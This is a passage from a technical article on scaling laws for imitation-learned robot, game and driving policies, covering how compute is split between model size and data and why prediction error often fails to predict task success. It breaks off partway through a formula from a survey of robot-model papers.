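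### Splitting a training budget

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of inputs the network processes. Depending on the network, an input can be a word fragment, a piece of an image or a whole image. If C is fixed, doubling the model halves the data it can train on. The usual formula for the error is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

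E is the irreducible error, the next two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The table illustrates this with invented constants. Both exponents are 0.3, the irreducible error is 0.20, and every row uses 6 × 10^18 operations.

| Parameters | Inputs | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
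| 10 million | 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 33 million | 30 billion | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 300 million | 3.3 billion | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The best split is 100 million parameters and 10 billion inputs. With ten times the budget, it would be about 316 million parameters and 32 billion inputs, and the error would fall to 0.34. In general, the best model size grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^b, where a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β). Both are 0.5 in this example. If the error fell more slowly with model size than with data, a would be larger than 0.5, because the model would have to grow faster than the data to reduce its part of the error at the same rate. The exponents a and b don't indicate how fast the error falls.

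A slightly wrong split between model size and training data does little harm. In the example, a model three times too large wastes about 30% of the compute, but one 50 times too large performs no better than a well-sized model trained with 1/45 of the compute.

To find the best split, researchers usually train models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets. Plotting error against model size at one budget gives a U-shaped curve, and fitting a power law to the lowest points of these curves gives a and b. Fitting the whole formula to all the runs takes less compute, but the result depends on the formula being accurate.

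### NetHack

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues applied this method to eight Atari games and to NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Games are convenient because a program can supply the demonstrations. For NetHack, a rule-based player called AutoAscend produced up to 55 billion recorded steps. The researchers used these steps to train models of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters.

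In NetHack, the model size that gave the lowest prediction error grew with training compute to the power of 0.61 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.71), and the best amount of data grew with compute to the power of 0.39. For the highest game score, the exponents were 0.51 and 0.49. With 40 billion recorded steps, the fitted laws gave a best model size of 138 million parameters for the lowest error and 32 million for the highest score. A robot company that chose its model size by prediction error alone might therefore train a model that is too large for its purpose.

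Tuyls and colleagues then trained the recommended models to test the extrapolation. At about seven times the largest computing budget used in the fit, the error matched the forecast almost exactly. The scores were slightly better than forecast. Their best model scored 7,784 when playing as a human monk, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier method trained only on recordings. The recordings averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve for the score levels off well below that.

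Part of the shortfall may come from limits on what the network could observe. AutoAscend tracks past events and uses its inventory, which earlier imitation models usually left out. Prediction error fell when the researchers gave the network a longer history, up to about 4,096 steps, and fell again when they added the inventory. Changing the architecture can therefore remove some of the error that looks irreducible.

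### How the network receives its images

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft compared the exponents of different architectures, which Tuyls and colleagues didn't do. The Microsoft team used 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. They trained some models to predict the player's next action, which is imitation, and others to predict the next image.

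They also tried two ways of feeding images to the network. One used a tokenizer, a separate network that turns each image into a few hundred codes, or tokens, each roughly describing the colour and texture of a small patch. The other used a small network that compressed the whole image into a single list of numbers. The table gives the exponent for the best model size under both fitting methods. The exponent for data is roughly 1 minus this number.

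| Prediction | Image input | Exponent from the best runs | Exponent from the whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's action | 540 tokens | No estimate | 0.32 |
| Player's action | One list of numbers | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With ten times the training compute, the model should be 2.1 times as large and trained on 4.8 times as much data if the exponent is 0.32, or 4.6 times as large and trained on 2.2 times as much data if it is 0.66.

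Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of computation used for each action. The model with the tokenizer processes 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens for every action it predicts, while the other design processes one input. A tokenized model with a million parameters therefore does about 556 times as much computation per action as the other design at the same size. The extra computation lets a small model represent a much more complicated policy, so the model needs far more data to reach its limit.

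The tokenized model also learns from a weaker signal. Only the action tokens count towards its error, about 3% of the tokens it processes, and the same action can have many causes. A player may run forward to chase an enemy or to escape one. To test this explanation, the team trained small models to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The exponent for model size was 0.63 when every character counted. It fell to 0.15 when only the last of 16 characters counted and the model had to predict only which of two arbitrary groups that character belonged to.

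The exact value of 0.32 is doubtful. It comes from fitting the whole formula, because most of the tokenized models were still improving when training ended, while the 0.66 comes from the best runs. Fitting the whole formula in both cases lowers the 0.66 to 0.47. The best tokenized models that Pearce and colleagues report had 2 million parameters at 10^18 operations and 11 million at 10^19, which implies an exponent of about 0.74.

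The difference in best size is better supported. At the same two budgets, the best models for predicting the next image had 27 million and 110 million parameters, at least ten times as many as the best imitation models, although both used the same tokenizer and type of network. A developer who chose the size of an imitation model based on work on world models could therefore make it ten or more times too large.

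The team used robot data only to test image prediction. On 14 days of recordings from a robot arm, the exponent for model size rose as the number of tokens per image increased, but these models had fewer than a million parameters. The extrapolation test also used image prediction. A model with 894 million parameters, trained with about ten times the compute of the fitted runs, came close to the predicted best combination of size and data. The team did not run an equivalent test for imitation.

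### Driving

The robotaxi company Waymo ran a similar study on 447,000 hours of driving by its safety drivers. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. The models received the map, the traffic lights and five seconds of tracked positions for nearby road users, but no camera images. They predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

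The lowest error at each compute budget fell as a power law, and adding a term for irreducible error improved the fit considerably. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that part of this error comes from their own set-up, because the dataset was limited, the training examples overlapped and the inputs left out much of what a driver can see.

The best model size grew with an exponent of 0.63 and the best number of training examples with an exponent of 0.44. Waymo describes this as increasing model size 1.5 times as fast as data. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on 2.8 times as many examples. (The product is a little over ten because Waymo estimated the two exponents separately.)

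For the same training compute, however, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Waymo's researchers suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language, and that most recordings show uneventful driving, so a model needs many hours of them to learn the rare situations. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest a further reason, which is that Waymo's network processes 849 tokens per example but only the 176 that describe future motion count towards the error.

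Small models are useful in cars, which have to make decisions quickly using an onboard computer. Waymo found that a small model could match a larger one by generating more candidate predictions, up to a point beyond which the larger model needed less compute. It also found that data from watching other road users can partly make up for a shortage of demonstrations. Ten miles of this data reduced the error on Waymo's own car about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations in that car.

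Larger models also drove better in simulation. Waymo fine-tuned models from across the range to follow a route, using the same small amount of compute for each, and tested them in 30-second drives among simulated and recorded traffic. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as pretraining compute grew, following a power law plus a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance. They also adjusted each model's assertiveness on the same scenarios they used for the final count, which may have made the results look slightly better.

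Other driving studies found much less improvement when the model drove the car. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025) trained models to turn camera images directly into a path, using 16 to 8,192 hours of driving data. The error on held-out recordings kept falling as the data increased. But in simulated highway driving with little traffic, the average distance the car travelled before leaving the road stopped increasing after 256 hours of data, at about a kilometre. A larger planning network and altered training images did not help.

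*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that prediction error followed a power law, but performance while driving followed a different pattern. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), imitation models drove better in simulation as the number of training scenes grew, but the improvement leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. Models trained by trial and error had far fewer collisions, despite training on at most 10,000 scenes.

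Several differences could explain why Waymo's results were better. Its models received tracked positions, which a simulator can reproduce accurately, while NVIDIA's received artificial camera images. Waymo's software also generated 128 possible plans at each step and chose one close to the average, favoring plans that made progress, whereas NVIDIA's model produced a single path. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of their plateau to compounding error and suggest adding recordings of a car recovering from mistakes. The contrast suggests that a larger budget improves driving only if the rest of the system can use the better predictions.

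NVIDIA's study also shows how much a forecast of data needs can depend on model size. A model with 18 million total parameters would need an estimated 273,000 more hours of driving to reduce its error by 5%. A version with 32 million parameters matched the smaller model's best error with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192, or 63% less data. The 273,000-hour estimate may be too low, because the team's earlier extrapolations were too optimistic. A curve fitted to results from up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that took 8,192.

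### GEN-0's "phase transition"

Generalist makes the strongest claim about model size for robot arms in its GEN-0 announcement. It compared the prediction error of versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters on a long task not included in pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the two larger ones kept improving with more training. Generalist calls the stall "ossification" and the difference between the models a "phase transition". It suggests that physical skills may need a minimum amount of computation, and notes that language models showed similar stalls at around 10 million parameters.

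An ordinary scaling law also predicts that a small model will stall. As the data term shrinks, the error of a model with N parameters levels off at E + A/N^α. If α were 0.3, the part of the error due to model size would be 1.8 times as large at 1 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but only 5% larger at 6 billion than at 7 billion. The smallest model would therefore stand apart from the other two even if there were no threshold between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters.

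Generalist reports no models between 1 and 6 billion parameters, the range where a threshold would have to be. The announcement also doesn't mention whether the team tuned the learning rate separately for each model, and an unsuitable rate could make a small model stop improving early.

Results from other models make a general minimum size unlikely. Waymo's driving models kept improving with fewer than 118 million parameters, and the error of the world model RoboJEPA fell steadily from 22 million parameters up. Neither is closely comparable to GEN-0, since Waymo's models don't process images and RoboJEPA doesn't output actions, but they show that a model can learn a good deal about physical motion with far fewer than a billion parameters.

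The stall is therefore more likely a limit of that model with that data and training procedure than a threshold for physical intelligence. Generalist could test this by training models with 2, 3 and 4 billion parameters, each at its own best learning rate. As model size increases, the level at which the error flattens would drop suddenly if there were a threshold, but gradually if the models followed an ordinary scaling law. In either case, 1 billion parameters seems too few for GEN-0's dataset.

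### Xiaomi's three sizes

Xiaomi trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters, which it calls 2B, 5B and 10B, on the same 20,000 hours of hand-held gripper data. Prediction error fell with each increase in size, but model size made less difference than the amount of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes that models of this size may already be large enough for the dataset, making the amount of data the main bottleneck.

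Increasing model size appeared to help more in the robot trials. After identical post-training, the three models succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts at the four household jobs in unfamiliar places. The failure rate fell from 39% to 21% as the model grew fourfold, an exponent of about 0.44. Xiaomi's failure rate fell with an exponent of about 0.3 as pretraining data increased, so by this measure doubling model size reduced failures at least as much as doubling the data.

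Most of the improvement came from the first increase in model size. Going from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters added only 4 percentage points, and the larger model did slightly worse at tidying the sofa (77% against 80%). The biggest gain was in storing shoes, where success rose from 58% to 75% and then 92%. Those percentages fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If each model had only 12 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between the smallest and largest models about one time in six.

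### A backbone of 552 billion parameters

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, tested much larger vision-language models. They used existing models with 2, 8, 32 and 552 billion parameters as the backbone, the part of a policy that processes the images and the instruction. They left each backbone's parameters unchanged and trained an identical network to turn its output into actions. The team comes from three Chinese universities and the robot company Galbot.

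The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The Goal tasks mainly test whether the policy follows the instruction, and the Long tasks require several steps in a row.

| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2B | Goal, 32B | Goal, 552B | Long, 2B | Long, 32B | Long, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 61.2% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 66.4% | 75.0% |
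| 25 | 85.2% | 90.4% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

A better backbone helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce. On the Goal tasks, the largest backbone did as well with 10 demonstrations (87.8%) as the smallest did with 50 (85.6%). On the Long tasks, the largest did worse with 10 demonstrations (75.0%) than the smallest did with 50 (82.4%). With 50 demonstrations of the Long tasks, the 8-billion-parameter backbone (87.2%) matched the largest.

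The pattern was different in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens unlike those in the training data. There the largest backbone's lead over the best smaller one grew from 5 to 9 percentage points when the team increased demonstrations from 30 to 100 per task. On a version of LIBERO with altered objects and surroundings, the largest backbone averaged 45.1% and no other exceeded 31.3%.

However, nearly all the improvement in these results came with the switch to the largest backbone, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rather than gradually as size increased. In RoboCasa, backbones from 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 22% and 26% with 30 demonstrations. On the altered version of LIBERO, one of the 32-billion-parameter backbones did worse than both of the 2-billion-parameter ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also differs from the other backbones in much more than size, including its training data and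 the number of tokens it passes to the action network per observation (568 instead of 212).

The figure of 552 billion parameters also overstates how much of the network controls the robot. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the policy runs only the first half of the network. This helps explain why the largest policy took only 1.9 times as long as the smallest to produce a sequence of actions (216 versus 115 milliseconds), though it needed four processors instead of one.

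Yu and colleagues compared three backbones on a real two-armed robot plugging in a phone charger. The largest succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts from familiar positions and 8 of 15 from unfamiliar ones, compared with 4 of 10 and 5 of 15 for the smallest. A policy using the backbone of π0.5, which is much smaller than DeepSeek's model but had already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10 and 7 of 15. These are too few attempts to tell whether the largest backbone is better than π0.5's. Robot pretraining seems to have made up for most of the difference in size, at least on this task.

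### What carries over between architectures

The curves have the same general shape in NetHack, Atari and driving. Error falls as a power law and in most cases levels off, and each compute budget has a best model size, with higher error for smaller or larger models. This similarity is useful for planning, but it is weak evidence that robots and language models follow a common law, because almost any system in which larger models and more data both bring diminishing returns would produce similar curves.

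The exponents and best model sizes vary too much to apply one system's values to another. Pearce and colleagues found exponents of 0.32 and 0.66 for the same game and the same type of prediction. With 100 times the computing power, the first exponent implies using 4.4 times the parameters and 23 times the data, while the second implies 21 times the parameters and 4.8 times the data. A company that starts with 100,000 hours of recordings and uses each of them once would have to collect about 2.2 million more hours under the first exponent and about 380,000 under the second. Even within Waymo's model, the error fell at different rates for the company's own car and for other vehicles.

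No company has published the equivalent numbers for robot arms. Generalist says that its laws for model size and data can together predict the best use of a pretraining budget, but its announcement does not give the constants. Xiaomi varied the data with one model size and the model size with one amount of data, so its results don't show which combination is best. Yu and colleagues varied backbone and demonstrations together, but other companies had already trained the backbones, and the comparison leaves out that compute. A robot company that wants a compute-optimal model would have to train models across its own grid of sizes and data amounts, and probably repeat part of the grid after changing how its network receives images.

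## From smaller prediction error to finished tasks

Choosing the best model size for a training budget minimizes prediction error within that budget, but a robot maker's customers pay for finished tasks, such as folded shirts. A robot with low prediction error can still fail at these tasks because its small mistakes can compound, taking it into situations that no demonstration covered.

### How small errors grow

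Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the classic upper bound on compounding error, which is of order εT² for a policy that errs with probability ε per step over T steps. The bound holds even for policies that never recover from a mistake, because it assumes a loss of 1 at the first wrong action and at every later step. A first mistake at step t then adds a loss of T − t + 1, and summing this over all t, weighted by ε, gives about εT²/2. They also found a problem with only three states in which the total loss does grow with T².

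The growth can be milder. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compared whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the first action on which they differ, the policy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations. The chance that they differ somewhere in an attempt is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. Foster and colleagues considered policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

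8R·ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the training program chooses among. If a finished task earns 1 and an unfinished one earns 0, then R is 1 and the limit does not depend on the task's length, T. If every step can earn 1, the limit grows with T. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall after the researchers put the rewards on a common scale.

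The result requires that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, and that the network uses the same parameters at every step. If demonstrators vary, as people folding shirts do, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². Under the ideal conditions, the upper limit on failures also halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles, which is an exponent of 1, but the exponents in the simulated assembly tasks of *The Curse of Precision* were only 0.06 to 0.72.

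A chess program can match an expert's move exactly, but no robot policy reproduces a joint angle exactly, so every action is slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions like these, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation grew by 10% per step, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

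The proof covers stable systems, meaning that disturbances fade if nobody reacts to them. It uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations, but the reactions that steady one make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. Any smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate the demonstrator therefore amplifies its errors in at least one of them. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that folding a shirt resembles it.

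Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies can avoid exponential growth in error by predicting actions in chunks or by generating them from noise, as diffusion models do. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, then proved that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. During a chunk, the policy does not react to its own deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and they fade. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a fast controller pulls them towards each target position. For less stable systems, the remedy is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some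 recordings, so that they include recoveries from small deviations.

If such methods keep errors from growing by more than a fixed factor, the robot's deviation from the demonstrator's path has an upper limit that follows a power law with the same exponent as prediction error. The theory still doesn't predict success rates, because a 2-millimetre deviation may stop a plug from going into its socket but make no difference when the robot drops a towel into a basket.

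### A hundred steps in a row

A simple model connects the two measures. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each fails with probability p independently of the others, and one failure ruins the attempt. The success rate is then

S = (1 − p)^100

Suppose also that p falls as a power law in the amount of data. Cutting p to a tenth then takes 100 times as much data if the exponent is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if it is 0.25. The table starts from a policy that fails 10% of its steps.

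| Failure per step | Success over 100 steps | Data needed, exponent 0.5 | Data needed, exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 1 | 1 |
| 3.2% | 4% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 37% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.32% | 73% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Failure per step plotted against data is a straight line on logarithmic axes, while task success plotted against the logarithm of the data is an S-shaped curve. With an exponent of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in data raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, and each of the next two raises it by more than 30. Going from 90% to 99% success then takes another hundredfold increase.

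A team that measures only success could therefore give up during the flat start, or expect the steep middle to continue. DYNA-2's lockbox task, where success jumped from zero to 90% with the last increase in video, may be an example of the steep middle. When success is close to 100%, the failure rate is roughly 100p, so it follows the same power law as p.

Task length matters as much as the data. A robot with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, the robot needs about a tenth of the failure rate per step.

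### When the robot can try again

In real tasks, steps are not independent, and many failures are reversible. If a robot can notice a failed step and repeat it once with the same 1% chance of failure, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 times. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 99%, even though first attempts are no more reliable. But if one failure in ten is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, that chance is only about 90%, and allowing more retries hardly changes it. Retries also help less when the robot repeats the same misjudgement.

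Ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of the public DROID dataset and found a recovery in 3.7% of the recordings. To teach recovery, they had operators watch a policy at work and take over when it was about to fail. The operator first moved the robot back to a familiar position, then demonstrated the step correctly, and the attempt ended there. They still trained the policy by ordinary imitation.

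After training on five hours of such data and ordinary demonstrations, a two-armed robot hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78% of 60 attempts (95% interval 66% to 87%). An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the 18-fold reduction in data is only approximate. Hu and colleagues found that, on their own robot, their method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting additional full demonstrations.

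Policies from later rounds of training made more recoveries, and their success rate rose roughly linearly with the average number of recoveries in successful attempts. Later rounds also had more data of every kind, so the correlation does not establish how much the recoveries contributed. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt forecasts of success based on hours of data alone. Five hours of demonstrations that include recoveries can raise the success rate far more than five hours of clean ones, and held-out error on clean demonstrations would barely reflect the difference.

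### Whether offline error predicts success

Researchers have long distrusted prediction error as a guide to success. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which introduced the robomimic benchmark, compared versions of policies saved during training in simulation. The version with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the most successful version. Newer experiments have found similar problems, even though robot policies have changed a great deal since then.

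*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports the most detailed test on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared the prediction errors of 82 trained policies with their results in 930 attempts.

Within each type of policy, lower error went with higher success, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. At 200 demonstrations, ranking the types of policy by error almost exactly reversed their ranking by success. The type with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This reversal arose partly because Cowling measured error over 24 future steps for that policy and up to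 100 for others, and errors grow with distance into the future.

The main cause was that this version of Diffusion Policy did not move the arm at all in 96% of its attempts, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot contain. The demonstrations began with a short pause, so a policy that stayed still matched those moments well. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although nothing in the prediction errors suggested an improvement. Four copies of another policy, SmolVLA, differed only in their random starting point and had prediction errors within about 1% of each other, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

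In attempts where the SmolVLA arm did move, lower error went with higher success. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Cowling takes this as evidence that the error is informative once the arm starts moving. But the correlation may again reflect the number of demonstrations, which tracked the error almost perfectly. All the results come from one task on one arm, and the tests were run in dimmer light than the demonstrations.

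Cowling's results also show that the choice of error measure matters. The training loss of diffusion and flow-matching networks measures how well they remove noise added to recorded actions. On held-out recordings, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the finished actions stayed level or fell by as much as 29%. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every such run at its first saved version. The label on a scaling curve for one of these policies therefore needs to state which of the two measures is plotted.

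Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Interval MSE* that averaging prediction error over a whole recording hides the moments that decide success. A gripper can carry a bottle along many paths, but it has to close around the neck accurately. They used an AI model to mark intervals such as grasping and insertion in each held-out recording, then measured error only there. They also smoothed the predictions as the robot's software would and did not penalize small differences in timing. The table gives rank correlations with success for simulated policies.

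| What differed between policies | Policies | Error over whole recording | Error at critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Amount of data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| All comparisons together | 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 |

The result for dataset size casts the most doubt on scaling laws. Among policies trained on 20% to 100% of the data, those with higher overall error tended to succeed more often. Choosing the policy with the lowest error would have lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points. However, the data varied only fivefold, and with just five policies, a correlation this strong in the wrong direction would occur by chance about one time in 24.

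Huang and colleagues used a real arm to test policies trained on Lin and colleagues' data, with four policies in each comparison. Error at critical moments ranked the policies in the correct order for pouring in new places, but for unplugging a charger in new places, policies with lower error tended to do worse. Different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations for the charger task, and a policy can have a high error simply because its style of movement differs from the held-out demonstrations. Huang and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing similar policies on short tasks, but do not propose it as a replacement for robot trials.

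Some evidence also supports prediction error as a measure of progress. NVIDIA reported a strong correlation between prediction error and task performance across its five models trained on human video, and Baniodeh and colleagues found fewer failures in simulated driving as the error fell. Both studies compared versions of the same design over a wide range of data or computing power. Falling error is a reasonable sign of progress in that setting, but little evidence supports using it to compare different designs or copies of a model trained on the same data.

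### Reverse KL divergence

Generalist reported reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as well as prediction error for GEN-0. This measure compares the actions a policy generates with those a demonstrator might take. It penalises actions the demonstrator would rarely choose, but hardly penalises leaving out some of the good ones. For example, it penalises a policy for reaching between a shirt's sleeves, but hardly for always reaching for the left sleeve first when demonstrators start with either.

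A recording contains only one action for each situation, so Generalist estimates the divergence by drawing several actions from the policy and placing a bell curve around each, and another around the recorded action. When the differences are small compared with the width of the curves, the formula comes to roughly

reverse KL ≈ (b² − v) / 2

where b is the distance from the recorded action to the policy's average action, and v is the variance of the policy's actions. The squared prediction error of a single draw averages b² + v. More varied actions therefore raise the prediction error but lower the reverse KL.

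This fits Generalist's observation about later training. Models with low prediction error and low reverse KL tended to do better after further training on demonstrations. Models with high prediction error and low reverse KL produced more varied actions. That variety can help with reinforcement learning, where a robot practises and training favours the actions that worked, because there are more actions to select from.

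Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets, and the one that mixed two types of recording from a single supplier had both the highest prediction error and the lowest reverse KL on workplace applications. A company choosing data by prediction error would have rejected that mixture, even if it planned to use reinforcement learning. Generalist published no robot success rates for these eight models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

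### What a pretraining curve can and cannot predict

A well-fitted pretraining curve can predict the error of the same model when it is pretrained on somewhat more of the same kind of data and then given the same later training. The curve can also help detect a faulty run and compare the cost of reaching a given error with more pretraining data or with more task data.

Converting the predicted error into a success rate requires information that the curve does not contain. Suppose a policy fails 1% of its steps, so it completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and the curve predicts a 20% lower prediction error with more data. If failures per step fall in proportion to the error, success rises to 45%. If they fall with the square of the error, it rises to 53%. If all the improvement is in how the arm moves between objects, success may stay at 37%.

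The curve also leaves out robot arms that never start, irreversible mistakes, the ability to retry, and anything engineers change after pretraining. A robot maker could cover more of these by testing policies from several points along the curve on the real task, with enough attempts for each, and fitting the failure rate directly. It would have to repeat the tests after changing the training or control method.

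### How GEN-1 reached 99%

GEN-1 shows how much can change after pretraining. Generalist AI published success rates for three tasks, including rates for a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

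In the comparison between the two versions of GEN-0, pretraining accounts for 45 percentage points of success rate. The remaining 35 points, from 64% to 99%, are harder to explain. If steps are independent, that gain requires reducing failures per step by a factor of 44. Generalist's pretraining data had not quite doubled, so the extra data could explain the whole reduction only if the scaling exponent were about 6. Reported exponents for pretraining data are around 0.3 or lower.

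Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the other changes Generalist made at the same time, such as reinforcement learning and new ways of running the model. A large amount of task data is unlikely to explain it, since the GEN-1 results took only about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist credits its new pretraining methods with more efficient use of computing power, and the changes after pretraining with higher performance on individual tasks. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed to the 35 points without a test that removes one change at a time.

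GEN-1 also folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Researchers cannot forecast such a gain from prediction error, because any departure from the demonstrator's timing counts as error. Generalist attributes the speed partly to learning from experience.

The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind each 99% success rate. If it was 99 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to 99.97%. Generalist also reports runs of 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes, more than 200 vacuums and over 1,800 blocks without human intervention. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would complete 200 boxes in a row about 13% of the time, so the box run is good evidence of a higher rate only if Generalist did not pick it from many runs.

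Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried fall short of 99% success, and that others need a higher success rate to be useful. A robot folding boxes continuously at GEN-1's speed would fold nearly 300 an hour, so a 1% failure rate would mean about three failed boxes an hour. Reducing that to about one every three hours would require a 99.9% success rate. With an exponent of 0.3, achieving this improvement through pretraining data alone would take more than 2,000 times as much data.

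## How evenly gains spread across tasks

GEN-1 reached 99% on three tasks, but a company may need a forecast for a different one, such as packing glassware. Its engineers may have a scaling curve for folding boxes, or for the average of many tasks. How well that curve predicts success at packing glassware depends on how similar scaling curves are across tasks.

The weakest claim is that every task improves as data, model size or computing power grows. A stronger claim is that every task follows the same kind of curve, such as a power law, but at its own rate. The strongest is that all tasks also share an exponent. If that were true, and failure rates fell toward zero with scale, one test of a new task would be enough to predict its whole curve. For example, if the shared exponent were 0.3, a robot that failed 60% of the time would fail about 30% of the time with ten times the data. If tasks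 share only the form of the curve, engineers have to test the new task with at least two amounts of data. If all they know is that every task improves, they have to test the new one at the scale they care about.

An average across tasks can hide differences in how quickly each one improves. The table shows this with invented numbers for two tasks that start with the same failure rate but have scaling exponents of 0.5 and 0.1.

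| Data | Failures, exponent 0.5 | Failures, exponent 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 40% | 28% |
| 100 | 5% | 32% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 13% |

The average failure rate does not follow a power law, even though the rate for each task does. Its exponent drops from 0.26 over the first tenfold increase in data to 0.14 over the last, because the slower-improving task accounts for a growing share of the remaining failures. Extrapolating from the first tenfold increase would predict an average failure rate of 9% at 1,000 times the data. The actual average would be 13%, which is not close to the failure rate of either task.

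Prediction error fell on all 16 task sets in the GEN-0 experiment and on all 16 in AIRoA-0. Success rates improved much less consistently.

### Exponents from hundreds of papers

The largest collection of curves comes from Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*. They went through 198 papers on robot models, covering navigation and planning as well as manipulation, and looked for success rates at several amounts of data, model sizes or amounts of computing power. About a fifth of the papers had them. To each curve they fitted

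F = A·x^(−a) + G

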